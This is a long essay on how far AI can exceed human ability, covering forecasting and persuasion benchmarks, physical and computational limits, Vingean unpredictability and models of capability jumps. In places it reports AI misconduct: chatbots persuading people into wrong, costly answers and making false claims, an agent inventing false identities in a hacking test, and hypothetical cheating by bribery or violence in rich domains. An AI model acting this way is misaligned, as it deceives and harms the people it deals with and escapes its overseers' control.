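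Harvey had a harder time with the multiplication paper, even though few people were better prepared to read it. After two weeks of work and long discussions with Claude, he understood only a small fraction of the paper, which the model seemed to absorb in a few minutes. Yuen (2026), in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, writes that the key ideas were buried in an AI proof in his own field, and that a version in Lean gave him no understanding. Part of the trouble is bad writing. Harvey made progress when he kept asking questions, as we would expect if the ideas are within human reach but poorly explained.

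Nobody has yet understood the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Reading it at one line every two seconds, eight hours a day, would take more than three years. Alpöge tried to write a version in ordinary language but gave it up as unreadable after it passed 250,000 pages, according to *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026). The mathematician Kevin Buzzard said, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true" (quoted in *After the heroes*, McBurnett, 2026). De Toffoli and Duede (2026) argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that an argument nobody can understand isn't a proof, since proofs exist to give people insight. That is a reasonable view of what mathematics is for, but it doesn't make the theorem less certain.

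The proof's length alone is poor evidence that its idea is beyond us. First proofs are often clumsy, and this one began to shrink soon after its release. Tao thinks mathematicians should now put less effort into being the first to prove a result and more into finding the right proof of it. If they can reduce the 17 million lines to an argument that a specialist can learn in a year, that will support Deutsch's universality and the view that machines are mainly faster and better read than we are. If the best number theorists still can't see why the Riemann hypothesis is true after years of work with patient AI tutors, the proof will be the first good example of thought that humans can't understand, which Deutsch says cannot exist.

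## Where prediction, computation and experiment set limits

Mathematics is close to the best case for extra intelligence because a proof doesn't require luck, a laboratory or other people's cooperation. In most other fields, success also depends on missing information, other people and slow physical processes. People who think the world limits the returns to intelligence tend to mention these obstacles together, but the evidence for them varies a lot. Researchers have proved some limits and measured others, but a few are assumptions that nobody could test while humans were the best performers.

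### Forecasting

There are now two good tests of Narayanan and Kapoor's first prediction, that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting elections and similar events. One is ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters. Its "market" questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and a program generates its "dataset" questions from databases of things like share prices and armed conflicts. According to Epoch AI, scores run from 0 to 100, with 50 for an uninformed guess. The formula is 100 × (1 − √B), where B is the Brier score adjusted for question difficulty.

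Superforecasters used to have a clear lead over language models. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.081 in 2025, against 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5 (lower is better). The institute's later post, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, put the lead at 0.017, or about a year of progress, and projected that AI would catch up around November 2026.

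In July, the institute could no longer statistically distinguish several AI systems from superforecasters, according to *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The best system came from Cassi AI. If it and the superforecasters were equally good, luck alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed about 41% of the time. For the entries from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was around 15%. Lightning Rod, a competitor, listed the superforecasters at 69.3 that month and its own model at 67.7, which correspond to Brier scores of about 0.094 and 0.104.

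Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast* that the superforecasters last took part in 2024, so AI had only caught up with their performance from two years earlier. The company has an obvious interest, but the point is fair. The original superforecasters and the latest models answered no questions in common, so the comparison depends entirely on the adjustment for difficulty, which the institute agrees grows less reliable with time. The superforecasters' market score also rests on only 57 questions. Early results can also mislead. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* reports that four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary list in March 2026, but only one still did in April, after more questions had resolved.

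The forecasting site Metaculus runs the other test, in which people and machines answer the same questions at the same time. It compares a team of ten professional forecasters, the Pros, with a team of the ten best bots, and hides the Pros' forecasts so the bots can't copy them. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bots' scores for each season. Zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the Pros did better.

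| Season | Bot team's score | Statistically clear win for the Pros? |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The scale is logarithmic, so a score of −20 means the bots gave the actual outcome a probability roughly 18% lower than the Pros did, and a score of −0.26 means a probability about 0.25% lower. The best individual forecasters are still people, but the number of Pros who beat every bot fell from nine of the ten in the spring to four in the summer.

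Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction has held so far, since nobody has shown that AI has a meaningful lead. But they made it in April 2025, when the bots were losing badly, so there has been little time to test it properly. The small change between spring and summer could mean that the bots are levelling off at the human level, or it could be noise, since the margin of error in the spring was nearly four points either way.

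Some evidence suggests that people had not reached the irreducible error. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes an AI system that its developers tested on 1,610 questions from a popular prediction market. The system did slightly worse than the market's odds, but a combination of the two did better than the odds alone. Adding a weaker forecaster should not have helped if the traders had already used all the available information, so the odds contained some avoidable error, though perhaps not much.

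Part of the machines' advantage seems to be speed. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) writes that an AI can do in half an hour the research that would take him a week. For a question about an election in Ethiopia, an agent from Preseen, a company he works with, read the results in Amharic from the election board's documents. Narayanan and Kapoor expected calculation to matter little in political forecasting, but de Neufville thinks people often rely on judgement because the full analysis would take them too long. If he is right, calculation matters more than it appears to.

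Estimates of how much room is left are mostly guesswork. Daniel Reeves, a computer scientist who expects little room, co-wrote a 2010 study in which prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3% on American football and 6% on box-office revenue. Astral Codex Ten replies that sports leagues deliberately keep teams evenly matched, which makes football unusually hard to predict. Metaculus's Pro forecasters score 0.13 Brier points better than they would by always guessing 50%, about three times the improvement the football markets achieved.

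The same essay then supposes that AI's eventual lead over people will match some earlier advance, such as the one from simple statistics to prediction markets or from chess champions to chess programs. Depending on the comparison, the best possible AI would give an average probability of 54% to 62% to events that will happen but that a prediction market puts at 50%. If the AI's probabilities were accurate on average, its Brier score on questions the market puts at 50% would be between 0.23 and 0.19, compared with the market's 0.25. The essay describes these as rough guesses, but they show how an AI could be clearly better than every human forecaster and still be wrong very often.

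Both tests also leave out conditional forecasts, which matter most for decisions. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, distinguishes ordinary questions, such as who will win an election, from conditional ones, such as how a Democratic victory would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute told him they thought AI was still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions.

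### Persuasion

Narayanan and Kapoor's second prediction concerns persuading people to act against their own interests, but the largest experiments have measured opinions. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, published in *Science* in December 2025, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 British adults talk to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. They compared participants' agreement with a political statement, on a scale from 0 to 100, with that of people who had not heard the arguments. The most persuasive combination of training and instructions moved opinions by about 16 points on average, and by 26 among people who were initially opposed. Between 36% and 42% of the effect remained a month later.

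Larger models were only slightly more persuasive. A tenfold increase in the computing used to train a model added about 1.6 points. At that rate, raising the effect from 10 points to 20 would take more than a millionfold increase. Two versions of GPT-4o released seven months apart differed by 3.5 points, so how developers refine a model after its initial training seems to matter more than its size. Training a model specifically to persuade raised its effect by up to 51%, and better instructions raised it by up to 27%. The most effective methods filled the conversation with factual claims, but they also increased the share of those claims that were false.

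An earlier experiment by Hackenburg and others, with about 26,000 Americans and 24 models, found that increasing a model's size did even less to make single written messages more persuasive. The largest models were barely more persuasive than models a tenth their size, mainly because the smaller ones could already write clearly and stay on topic.

Persuasion also depends on the audience. In a study published in *Nature* in December 2025, Hause Lin and colleagues had chatbots discuss real candidates with voters. A chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris before the 2024 American election moved likely Trump voters about four points on a 100-point scale. Similar conversations in Canada and Poland moved opposing voters by about ten. Americans had already heard a great deal about both candidates, so a persuader had less new to tell them, however clever it was.

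A smaller experiment comes much closer to the prediction. In 2025 Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues gave 1,242 people a quiz and paid them for right answers. A persuader, either another person or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, tried to talk them into a particular answer, which was sometimes wrong. When it was wrong, people went along with Claude about 46% of the time and with human persuaders about 35%. They lost money by doing so, which means Claude was better than the human persuaders at getting people to act against their own interests.

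This doesn't quite refute Narayanan and Kapoor. The human persuaders had a cash bonus to motivate them but no special training, and getting a quiz answer wrong matters far less than losing your life savings. Still, Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now an old model, and an experiment comparing models with professional salespeople would be easy to run. Nobody has measured an upper limit for persuasion. The results do suggest that a more intelligent model isn't automatically much more persuasive, at least when talking to a stranger for a few minutes.

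### Weather

The best-studied limit is in weather forecasting. In 1982 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz compared successive forecasts from the European weather centre and estimated that small errors double in about two and a half days. More detailed models later lowered the estimate to about a day and a half. If this doubling were the only constraint, forecasters could look as far ahead as they liked, because each halving of the error in their measurements would gain them another day and a half.

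Lorenz had already found a more serious obstacle in 1969. Errors grow faster in small features than in large ones. A mistake about one thunderstorm can double within an hour or so, then spread to the surrounding weather system, and eventually to the whole continent. In the simplest theory of turbulence, the time an error takes to spread to features twice as large shrinks with the two-thirds power of their size. Suppose that forecasters map the weather in twice as much detail and gain one day. The next doubling of detail gains them only 0.63 of a day (2<sup>−2/3</sup>), the one after that 0.40, and so on. The total is

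1 + 0.63 + 0.40 + 0.25 + … ≈ 2.7 days,

no matter how many times they repeat it. Lorenz's own calculation put the limit at about 17 days for the largest features of the atmosphere, and meteorologists usually round this to two weeks.

Nobody has proved that the real atmosphere behaves this way, but simulations give similar answers. In 2019 Fuqing Zhang and colleagues estimated that forecasts of day-to-day weather were useful for about ten days, and that measuring the initial conditions ten times as accurately would add up to five more. Machines already make the best weather forecasts, so the remaining room for improvement is measured from today's forecasting systems, and it amounts to several days.

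A study from 2025 seemed to break this limit. Trent Vonich and Gregory Hakim used GraphCast, a Google DeepMind model that learned to forecast from decades of past weather. They chose starting times twice a day throughout 2020 and did the following for each:

1. They ran GraphCast from the best available map of the weather at that moment.
2. They compared its forecast with what the weather went on to do.
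3. They calculated which small changes to the starting map would have made the forecast more accurate, made those changes, and ran it again.

After many repetitions, the average error ten days ahead had fallen by 86%, and the forecasts were still better than a simple average of past weather more than 30 days ahead.

The second step requires the weather that a forecaster is trying to predict. Vonich and Hakim showed that a starting map exists from which GraphCast can forecast a month ahead, but nobody could have found that map at the time. Their result is therefore about how much better forecasts could be with better knowledge of the starting conditions, and it doesn't lengthen any forecast that people can make today.

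It may not prove even that much, because the starting map contains millions of numbers, and some of the changes may have compensated for GraphCast's own faults instead of correcting the map. When Vonich and Hakim gave the improved maps to another model, Huawei's Pangu-Weather, the error fell by at most 21%, at four days. In 2023 Tobias Selz and George Craig found that tiny errors grow more slowly in Pangu-Weather than in models built from the laws of physics. If GraphCast shares this flaw, its atmosphere is easier to predict than the real one.

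### Computation

Some problems look much harder to solve than to check. Anyone can check in a few minutes that a school timetable never puts a teacher in two rooms at once, but finding a timetable that works may take far longer. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve quickly, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size n, such as n² or n³. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check that quickly. Most experts believe that P and NP are different, which would mean that some problems in NP cannot be solved quickly, but nobody has proved it.

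If P and NP differ, no mind, however intelligent, has a quick method that is guaranteed to solve every case of the hardest problems in NP. For some of these problems, even a genius has almost no advantage over chance in the worst case. One such problem starts with a long list of conditions such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true", each involving three different letters. The goal is to satisfy as many conditions as possible. Setting each letter to true or false by flipping a coin satisfies seven eighths of them on average. In 1997 Johan Håstad proved that if P and NP differ, no quick method can guarantee noticeably better results on every list, even when all the conditions can be satisfied at once.

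Yet engineers routinely use programs that satisfy millions of conditions at once. These conditions describe highly structured things like computer chips, and the programs exploit that structure. Random lists of conditions are often easy too, and become hard mainly when there are about 4.3 conditions for each letter. Programs can also solve large cases of the problem of finding the shortest route through a set of cities. In 2006 a team including David Applegate and William Cook found the shortest route through 85,900 points and proved that it was the shortest, although the number of possible routes has more than 386,000 digits.

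A worst-case limit therefore implies little about the cases people care about, and it doesn't show that human ability is near the limit. It also applies only to answers that are guaranteed to be correct. A delivery company can usually save nearly as much money with a route that is 1% longer than the shortest one. Codebreaking is an exception, because cryptographers choose problems they believe are hard in typical cases as well, but they haven't proved this either.

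Assumptions of this kind can fail, as the one about the Fourier transform did. Genewein and colleagues mention that AI systems from OpenAI and Anthropic have produced candidate refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, under which the work needed for lists like Håstad's must grow exponentially with the number of letters. A refutation wouldn't make the problem easy. A method that took 2<sup>√n</sup> steps for n letters would refute the hypothesis, but it would still take 2<sup>100</sup> steps, about 10<sup>30</sup>, for 10,000 letters.

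### Physics

Landauer's minimum energy for erasing a bit, about 3 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules, follows from the second law of thermodynamics. In 2012 Antoine Bérut and colleagues confirmed it by using lasers to erase a bit stored in the position of a tiny glass bead.

Today's chips use far more energy than Landauer's minimum. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip from 2022, performs about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second on 700 watts, or 7 × 10<sup>−13</sup> joules per operation. That is more than 200 million times the minimum for erasing one bit. If each operation must erase about a thousand bits, which is only a rough guess, the chip still uses about 200,000 times the minimum.

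Conventional chips will probably stop improving long before they reach Landauer's minimum. In 2023 Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI added up the energy these chips lose in switching, wiring and leakage, and estimated that they could become about 200 times more energy-efficient. Going much further would take a different kind of hardware. Landauer's minimum applies only when a machine erases information. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that a computer can in principle do any calculation without erasing anything, but nobody has built a useful machine that works this way.

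In 1962 the physicist Hans Bremermann proposed a limit on how fast matter can process information. He combined Einstein's E = mc² with quantum mechanics, which ties the rate at which a system can change to its energy, and concluded that a kilogram of matter can process at most about 1.4 × 10<sup>50</sup> bits a second. An H100 chip, in a device weighing a kilogram or so, handles perhaps 10<sup>16</sup>, which is lower by a factor of about 10<sup>34</sup>. No one expects to close this gap, because a machine near the limit would have to use all of its mass as energy, under conditions like those in an explosion.

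Bremermann's limit rules out some computations. A computer with the mass of the Earth, running for the whole age of the Earth, could process only about 10<sup>92</sup> bits, so it could not have examined all of the 2 × 10<sup>170</sup> legal positions in Go. But programs far better than any human player run on a single graphics card, because they look at a tiny fraction of the positions and choose them well. We therefore can't infer how well a machine can do a task from the fact that it can't search every possibility.

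### Experiment

In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski put the same strain of bacteria into twelve flasks to watch it evolve. The bacteria go through six to seven generations a day. After about 15 years, those in one flask began to feed on citrate, a chemical that had been in the liquid all along. No amount of thought would have made the bacteria divide faster, but the wait was long because nobody knew which genetic changes would let them use citrate. Once Lenski's group knew which change mattered most, they could insert it directly and give other bacteria some of the same ability.

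Other delays come from statistics. Suppose 10% of patients with a disease die within five years, and a new drug would reduce this to 9%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement by the usual standard, a trial must follow about 13,500 patients on the drug and as many on a placebo for five years. A more intelligent researcher using this design would need just as many patients, but could get an answer faster by measuring something that changes sooner. In the 1990s doctors learned to judge HIV drugs by the amount of virus in the blood, which falls within weeks, instead of waiting to see who became ill or died.

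If AI speeds up only the early stages of research, such as producing ideas, the bottleneck moves to later stages, such as testing and checking. A laboratory that can run 50 experiments a year will still run 50 if AI generates 5,000 hypotheses instead of 500, and its backlog of untested hypotheses will grow.

How long a backlog of untested ideas would last depends on its cause. It may be impossible to speed up the experiments, or the laboratory may need more equipment and technicians, which money can buy. The backlog may also build up because AI supplies many ideas but is little help in picking the best ones, in which case a more able system might choose well enough to shorten it. Nobody knows how much of the bottleneck would remain after a decade of effort to remove it.

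### What DeepMind's list leaves open

Genewein and colleagues list the limits that would apply to any superintelligence: physics, slow experiments, hard computations, ignorance, the time and energy it takes to build things, and results in logic showing that no method can answer every mathematical question. They regard many of these limits as well understood, but concede that the list does "not easily allow for making predictions" about particular feats, such as curing ageing, simulating a whole human brain or returning the climate to its preindustrial state.

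Ageing shows why. None of the limits on the list rules out a body that repairs itself for centuries, and bowhead whales can live for about 200 years. But that doesn't mean any treatment would work in people, or that anyone could find one without decades of trials. Settling the question would require learning a great deal more about ageing.

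## Why a more able mind is hard to predict

A mind that knew more than we do about ageing might choose a treatment that no doctor had considered. A system more able than we are can therefore surprise us with its methods, even if we know what it is trying to do and that it will succeed.

Vinge met this problem early in his career. After a story about a chimpanzee linked to a computer, he tried to write one about the first human with artificially increased intelligence. The magazine editor John Campbell rejected it in a letter, writing "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else". Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* quotes the letter. Arbital was an online encyclopedia for which Yudkowsky wrote much of the material on AI. It called the problem Vingean unpredictability, meaning that we can't predict the exact actions of an agent that is better than us at choosing them.

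### If you could predict the move, you could play it

The argument is easiest to follow in chess:

1. Suppose you could always work out what a better player would do, whatever the position.
2. You could then make that move yourself.
3. If you did so on every turn, you would play as well as they do.
4. But they are better than you, so you can't always work out what they would do.

Deep Blue's programmers knew how their program chose its moves. But once it played better than they did, they could no longer predict its moves.

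Yampolskiy's *Unpredictability of AI* (2019) turns this into a proof that no person can consistently predict the decisions of a superintelligence. The proof covers only predictions that people make with their own skill. Someone with a copy of a chess program can predict its move without getting any better at chess, by running the copy on the same position with the same settings. Developers can test a copy of an AI in much the same way, but they can only try the situations they think of, and the results are reliable predictions only if the copy behaves in the test as the original will in use.

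The argument also allows partial prediction, as Yampolskiy accepts. You might foresee 38 of a champion's 40 moves in each game and still lose every time because of the other two.

Greater skill doesn't make a weaker player easy to predict either, because the weaker player makes mistakes. According to Yosha Chess' *Oracle*, the preferred move of the chess engine Stockfish matches an amateur's move only 39% of the time. Maia, a much weaker program that learned from human games, correctly predicts the move about 52% of the time.

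### Predicting the result without the steps

Yudkowsky's essay *Belief in Intelligence* (2008) considers what it means to believe that Kasparov is a better chess player than another grandmaster. Yudkowsky is a weak player, so in any position he would guess the same move for both. He concludes that his belief is a prediction about the result of the game, namely that Kasparov will probably win.

He compares this to being driven to the airport by a friend in an unfamiliar city. He can't predict a single turn, but he is confident that they will arrive, and he would be equally confident if they had started from a different house. He only needs to know that his friend wants him to catch the flight, knows the city and can plan a route.

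Kasparov's opponent can see the whole board and still can't predict his next move, because the opponent lacks the skill to work out what follows from the position. Some readers thought there was nothing special about being able to predict an outcome but not the steps to it. One pointed out that a thermostat set to 20°C will keep a room at 20°C, although nobody can say when the heating will come on. But the thermostat follows a simple rule, so someone who knew the weather and how many people were in the room could predict every switch.

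In *Expected Creative Surprises*, published a day earlier, Yudkowsky had shown how this differs from randomness. He imagined writing down the probability he would give to each move Kasparov might make in every possible position. A computer would then pick its moves at random with those probabilities. On every turn he would be exactly as unsure of the computer's move as of Kasparov's, yet he would easily beat the computer and lose badly to Kasparov.

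Suppose that in each position he gives a total of 5% to moves that look like blunders. The computer then has only a 13% chance (0.95<sup>40</sup>) of getting through 40 moves without playing one. Kasparov will sometimes play one of these moves too, but nearly always because it isn't a blunder. A strange move is therefore good news for the computer's opponent but bad news for Kasparov's. Kasparov presumably compared it with the move we expected and thought it was better, so it is probably stronger than it looks.

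Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* describes the extreme case, an efficient agent, whose choices we can't expect to improve on. If we think we see a better move than such an agent has made, we have probably missed something. Real machines only come close to this, so even a far better player's strange move is occasionally a mistake. Stockfish can beat any human, but *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* describes drawn positions that the engine wrongly evaluates as winning.

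To predict who will win, we also need to know what each side starts with. titotal's *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?* reports games against Stockfish by an amateur rated about 1100, whose chance of winning on equal terms would be about one in a million. The amateur lost every game when Stockfish started without a knight, but won about 2% of games when it started without a rook, about half when it started without its two bishops, and about 90% when it started without its queen. Outside chess, the two sides rarely start equal, so we may not be able to predict the winner just from knowing which side is more intelligent.

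We also need to know what the agent wants. We know Kasparov wants to win, but developers may not know exactly what goals an AI has picked up in training. Some predictions are possible even then. In Arbital's example, if we found an alien machine full of superconducting cables, we could infer that its makers wanted to move electricity without wasting any, even if we had no idea what the electricity was for. Bostrom, whom Yampolskiy quotes, was confident that a superintelligence would spread through space in all directions at a large fraction of the speed of light. Yudkowsky's argument allows broad predictions like this, but Bostrom's assumes that the superintelligence would want to expand.

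### On the board and off it

How much a better mind can surprise us depends on the domain it is acting in. It can surprise us most in a rich domain, meaning one where we can neither find all the best strategies by searching nor rule out unexpected ones.

Noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) on paper meets neither condition. There are only 255,168 possible games, and a computer can check them all in moments. People can learn to play perfectly, and even the most intelligent opponent imaginable could do no better than draw with someone who has.

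Chess on paper meets the first condition but only part of the second. Nobody can search all its positions, and a program can find a winning plan that no human saw. But the rules set some limits that no amount of intelligence can change. For example, a king and a bishop can never checkmate a lone king. A program can surprise us only by its choice among legal moves. Yudkowsky (2015) writes in *Cognitive uncontainability* that a novice can't imagine everything a chess program might do on the board, but knows that the program won't reach out and upset the board.

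A human opponent could do that. Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich* lists other ways to win a real game of chess, such as annoying the opponent, offering a bribe, swapping pieces when nobody is looking, or tampering with the cameras so that the opponent seems to have cheated. Even noughts and crosses becomes rich when it is played in the real world. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, a machine that can't win on the board gets onto the internet and offers a bystander $20,000 to punch its opponent.

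The actions open to the player therefore matter more than the game itself. A program that can only name a move has few ways to cheat, but an AI agent that can send messages, spend money and write code has many. The Anthropic agent that invented false identities during a hacking test used one of them.

### Things built to be simple

Arbital claims that almost all real situations are rich, or could be for all we know, because most things affect many others. Its notes mention a difficulty with this reasoning. A pebble thrown on Earth pulls very slightly on the Moon, but nobody could use pebbles to steer the Moon. A connection makes a situation richer only if someone can use it to get what they want.

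People have also built many things to leave no room for cleverness. In an old mechanical signal box, notched metal bars stop the signaller from setting two routes that would make trains collide. A brilliant signaller has no more ways around the bars than a beginner. In the 1870s American banks began to fit their vaults with time locks, because robbers had been forcing bank managers to open the doors at night. Once the lock was set, even the manager couldn't open the vault before morning, so threatening him was useless. The locks didn't protect against explosives, which burglars went on using.

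Lotteries are also simple by design. In 2003 Jerry Selbee, a retired shopkeeper, read the rules of a Michigan lottery called Winfall. When the jackpot passed $5 million and nobody won it, the money went into the smaller prizes, and Selbee realised that in those weeks a ticket was worth more than it cost. He and his wife made millions of dollars from Winfall and a similar game in Massachusetts. They broke no rules and needed only school arithmetic, but their strategy surprised people who thought they were running a game of pure chance.

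These cases suggest that we can make a situation simple for an agent with only a few possible actions, but that this is much harder for an agent that can act on everything around it. Arbital allows for one sort of exception, a machine whose only job is to say what can be proved from a fixed set of axioms. The claim is probably right for an AI with access to people, money and computers. But nobody could count situations to test the words "almost all", so the claim works best as a rule of caution. We should be able to say what makes a situation simple before we rely on its simplicity.

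### Strategies we would not recognise

Yudkowsky calls an agent cognitively uncontainable if we can't hold all its possible strategies in our minds. We could often still recognise a good strategy if someone showed it to us. According to a blog post on the free chess website Lichess, the chess engine Stockfish is playing the same game as everyone else, only better, though players sometimes dismiss a surprising suggestion as an "engine move" that makes no sense to humans.

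*Strong uncontainability* describes the harder case, in which the best strategy depends on facts we don't know. Its example is someone in the tenth century who wants to cool a house. They could build somewhere colder or run a stream through the living room. A modern engineer would suggest an air conditioner, in which a liquid evaporates at low pressure and absorbs heat from the room. An electric motor then compresses the vapour, making it hot enough to release that heat outdoors.

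A tenth-century reader would not have invented the air conditioner. Even with a perfect blueprint, they would see no reason to expect it to cool a room, because they would not know how pressure affects temperature or that electricity can drive a motor. We might be equally unable to judge a plan from a much more able mind.

The strongest reason to expect such plans is that people have often wrongly thought they knew all the important laws of nature. Some domains also remain poorly understood, especially human psychology, where people keep finding surprising ways to influence one another.

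But the air conditioner example shows the power of knowledge more clearly than that of intelligence. Tenth-century people had much the same brains as we do, and a patient teacher could have explained the device to them. The knowledge behind it took centuries of experiments, and an AI would also need some way to learn facts that we don't know. The example fits Deutsch's view that people can understand anything, given time. It doesn't show that there are ideas no teacher could explain to us. Grandmasters have learned from AlphaZero, which is a small piece of evidence that some machine discoveries can be taught.

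We also know some domains well enough to rule things out. *Strong uncontainability* mentions that no chemical reaction between ordinary substances will turn lead into gold, however clever the chemist. That limit holds, but only for chemistry. Between 2015 and 2018, physicists at CERN made about 29 trillionths of a gram of gold from lead when lead nuclei passed very close to one another at almost the speed of light. Anyone who had concluded that lead could never become gold would have been wrong.

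### How surprise depends on room

Vingean surprise disappears in a domain where the best humans already play perfectly, because there is no room above us and no strategy can do better than theirs. We might not know which of several equally good moves a machine will choose, such as a corner or the centre in noughts and crosses, but it can't beat us with a move we had missed.

If a machine is more able than people, some of its choices must differ from the ones we would have made, since identical choices would bring identical results. But its methods needn't surprise us. A pocket calculator is far better than any person at long multiplication because it follows a known procedure quickly and without mistakes. More room above human ability makes a machine's methods more surprising only when that room contains strategies we don't know.

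A problem can also be complex without leaving much room for greater intelligence to help. The atmosphere is immensely complicated, but a reader commenting on *When do brains beat brawn in chess* points out that extra intelligence would hardly help anyone predict the weather a year ahead.

How surprising an agent is also depends on how much the observer knows. The AI researcher Abram Demski argues in *Vingean Agency* that this kind of unpredictability disappears once the observer knows more than the agent. We can work out how ants find the food in a kitchen, but someone who has never studied ants sees only that they find it. Moves that had once astonished Go professionals became ordinary to them as they learned from programs.

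### Different minds and easy checks

A mind can also surprise us without being better than us. Yudkowsky points out that in a rich domain, a machine that is less able overall might still search possibilities that people find hard to explore. The program that beat KataGo by surrounding a ring of stones did this, although ordinary amateurs could beat it. Surprise doesn't even require a mind. The physicist Stephen Wolfram argues that some very simple programs behave in such complex ways that we can find out what they will do only by running them. Wolfram Science notes that people find it hard to believe that a system with definite rules could be truly unpredictable, so they tend to credit anything that behaves in a complex way with some kind of freedom. A surprising action is therefore evidence of a superior mind only if such actions succeed repeatedly.

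Some solutions, like school timetables, are much easier to check than to find. In 1903 the mathematician Frank Nelson Cole showed that 2<sup>67</sup> − 1 is the product of 193,707,721 and 761,838,257,287. He said finding these two numbers had taken him three years of Sundays, but anyone can multiply them in a few minutes. Similarly, a computer could verify a proof of the Riemann hypothesis before anyone understood it.

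When we can't calculate whether a solution will work, we can sometimes try it. In 1721 doctors in London gave six condemned prisoners a mild case of smallpox to see whether this would protect them. All six survived and were freed, and the practice spread, although nobody yet knew what caused the disease. The tenth-century reader could likewise switch on the air conditioner and feel the cold air. But some plans, such as reforming an entire economy, are too slow or too risky to try first.

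Yampolskiy concludes that unpredictability makes perfectly safe AI impossible. He cites Rice's theorem, under which no single method can decide, for every possible program, whether it will behave in a certain way. Engineers can still design a particular program so that they can check its behavior. In 2009, for example, an Australian team proved that seL4, the core of an operating system, did what its specification required.

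A check of this kind only covers what someone thought to specify, which is a serious weakness in a rich domain. An hour's trial would have shown the tenth-century reader that the air conditioner cooled the room, but not that the coolant could destroy the ozone layer. The chemists who introduced such coolants around 1930 missed this too, and nobody worked it out until 1974.

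## Whether more room makes sudden jumps more likely

An AI can surprise us by how suddenly it improves as well as by its methods. A sudden jump is a gain in capability much larger than the earlier trend would give over the same time. More room above human level makes larger jumps possible, because a machine at that level can't gain more than the room that exists. But it doesn't necessarily make jumps more likely, since AI could also cross that room at a steady pace.

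### One growth rate and three limits

The logistic equation, a standard description of growth that levels off at a limit, shows how room and speed interact:

dA/dt = kA(1 − A/K)

A is ability, with human level set at 1, and dA/dt is its growth rate. K is the limit on ability. The constant k sets the speed of growth, and a value of 0.69 makes ability double every year while it is far below the limit. The part in brackets is close to 1 when A is far below K and shrinks towards zero as A approaches K, which brings growth to a stop. The table gives the results for three limits.

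| Limit (K) | Ability one year after human level | Largest gain in any one year | Middle of that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.33 | 0.34 | The moment AI reaches human level |
| 100 | 1.98 | 17 | 6.6 years later |
| 1,000,000 | 2.00 | 170,000 | 20 years later |

The largest gain in one year is always about 0.17 times K, so a higher limit allows a proportionally larger gain. But at human level, growth rates in the last two cases differ by only 1%, although one has 10,000 times as much room left as the other. Four years later, ability has reached 13.9 in one case and 16 in the other, and we measure AI too roughly to detect even that difference. Steady progress up to human level is therefore good evidence against a limit just above us, because with a limit of 2 the growth rate would already have halved. But it is almost no evidence of how far away a more distant limit is.

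None of the three cases contains a sudden jump. Even with the highest limit, ability never grows by a larger percentage per year than it did at the start. In the year of the largest absolute gain, it rises 41%, from about 414,000 to 586,000, while someone extending the early trend would have expected it to double.

The units are also arbitrary. On a scale that counts doublings, the gain of 170,000 human levels is half a unit, while the gain in each of the early years was a full unit. It is unclear whether 170,000 human levels would mean a far better mind or just the work of 170,000 people.

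### When growth itself speeds up

A sudden jump requires growth to accelerate, and the usual reason to expect this is that AI will take over the work of improving AI. In the simplest case, which Ord mentions, AIs doing this work make everything happen ten times as fast, so each year brings a decade of ordinary progress. If this began at human level in the three cases above, ability a year later would be 2.0 with the lowest limit, 91 with the middle one and about 1,020 with the highest. The effect of the same acceleration therefore ranges from small to huge, depending on how much room there is.

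AI could also speed up its own development more and more as it improves. Economists often model this by making the rate of improvement, dA/dt, proportional to the AI's ability, A, raised to some power. If the power is 1, growth is exponential. If it is even slightly higher, the growth rate itself keeps rising and the equation gives infinite ability on a definite date. Many people treat this as a sign of how abrupt the change would be, though hardly anyone takes the infinity literally.

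Ord shows that growth can outpace every exponential and still be finite at all times. This happens, for example, when dA/dt is proportional to A × log A. Growth could follow this equation if A were the number of AI researchers and each one contributed a little more when there were more colleagues to learn from.

How long each round of improvement takes matters even more. These equations treat progress as continuous, but one AI system has to design and train the next, which takes time. If no round can be shorter than some minimum, only a limited number can happen before any given date, so ability stays finite however much each round adds. Ability can become infinite only if the rounds get shorter so quickly that infinitely many fit into a finite time.

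Ord illustrates this with an example from Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, who in 1985 imagined computers taking over the design of faster computers. If the first doubling of speed takes two years, the designers then work twice as fast and need only one year for the next, then six months, and so on. These times add up to four years, after which speed is infinite. Now suppose that no doubling can take less than a month. After four years the machines have doubled their speed only six times, making them 64 times as fast as at the start. From then on their speed doubles every month, or grows about 4,000-fold a year. Speed no longer becomes infinite, but this would still be an enormous jump if there were room for it.

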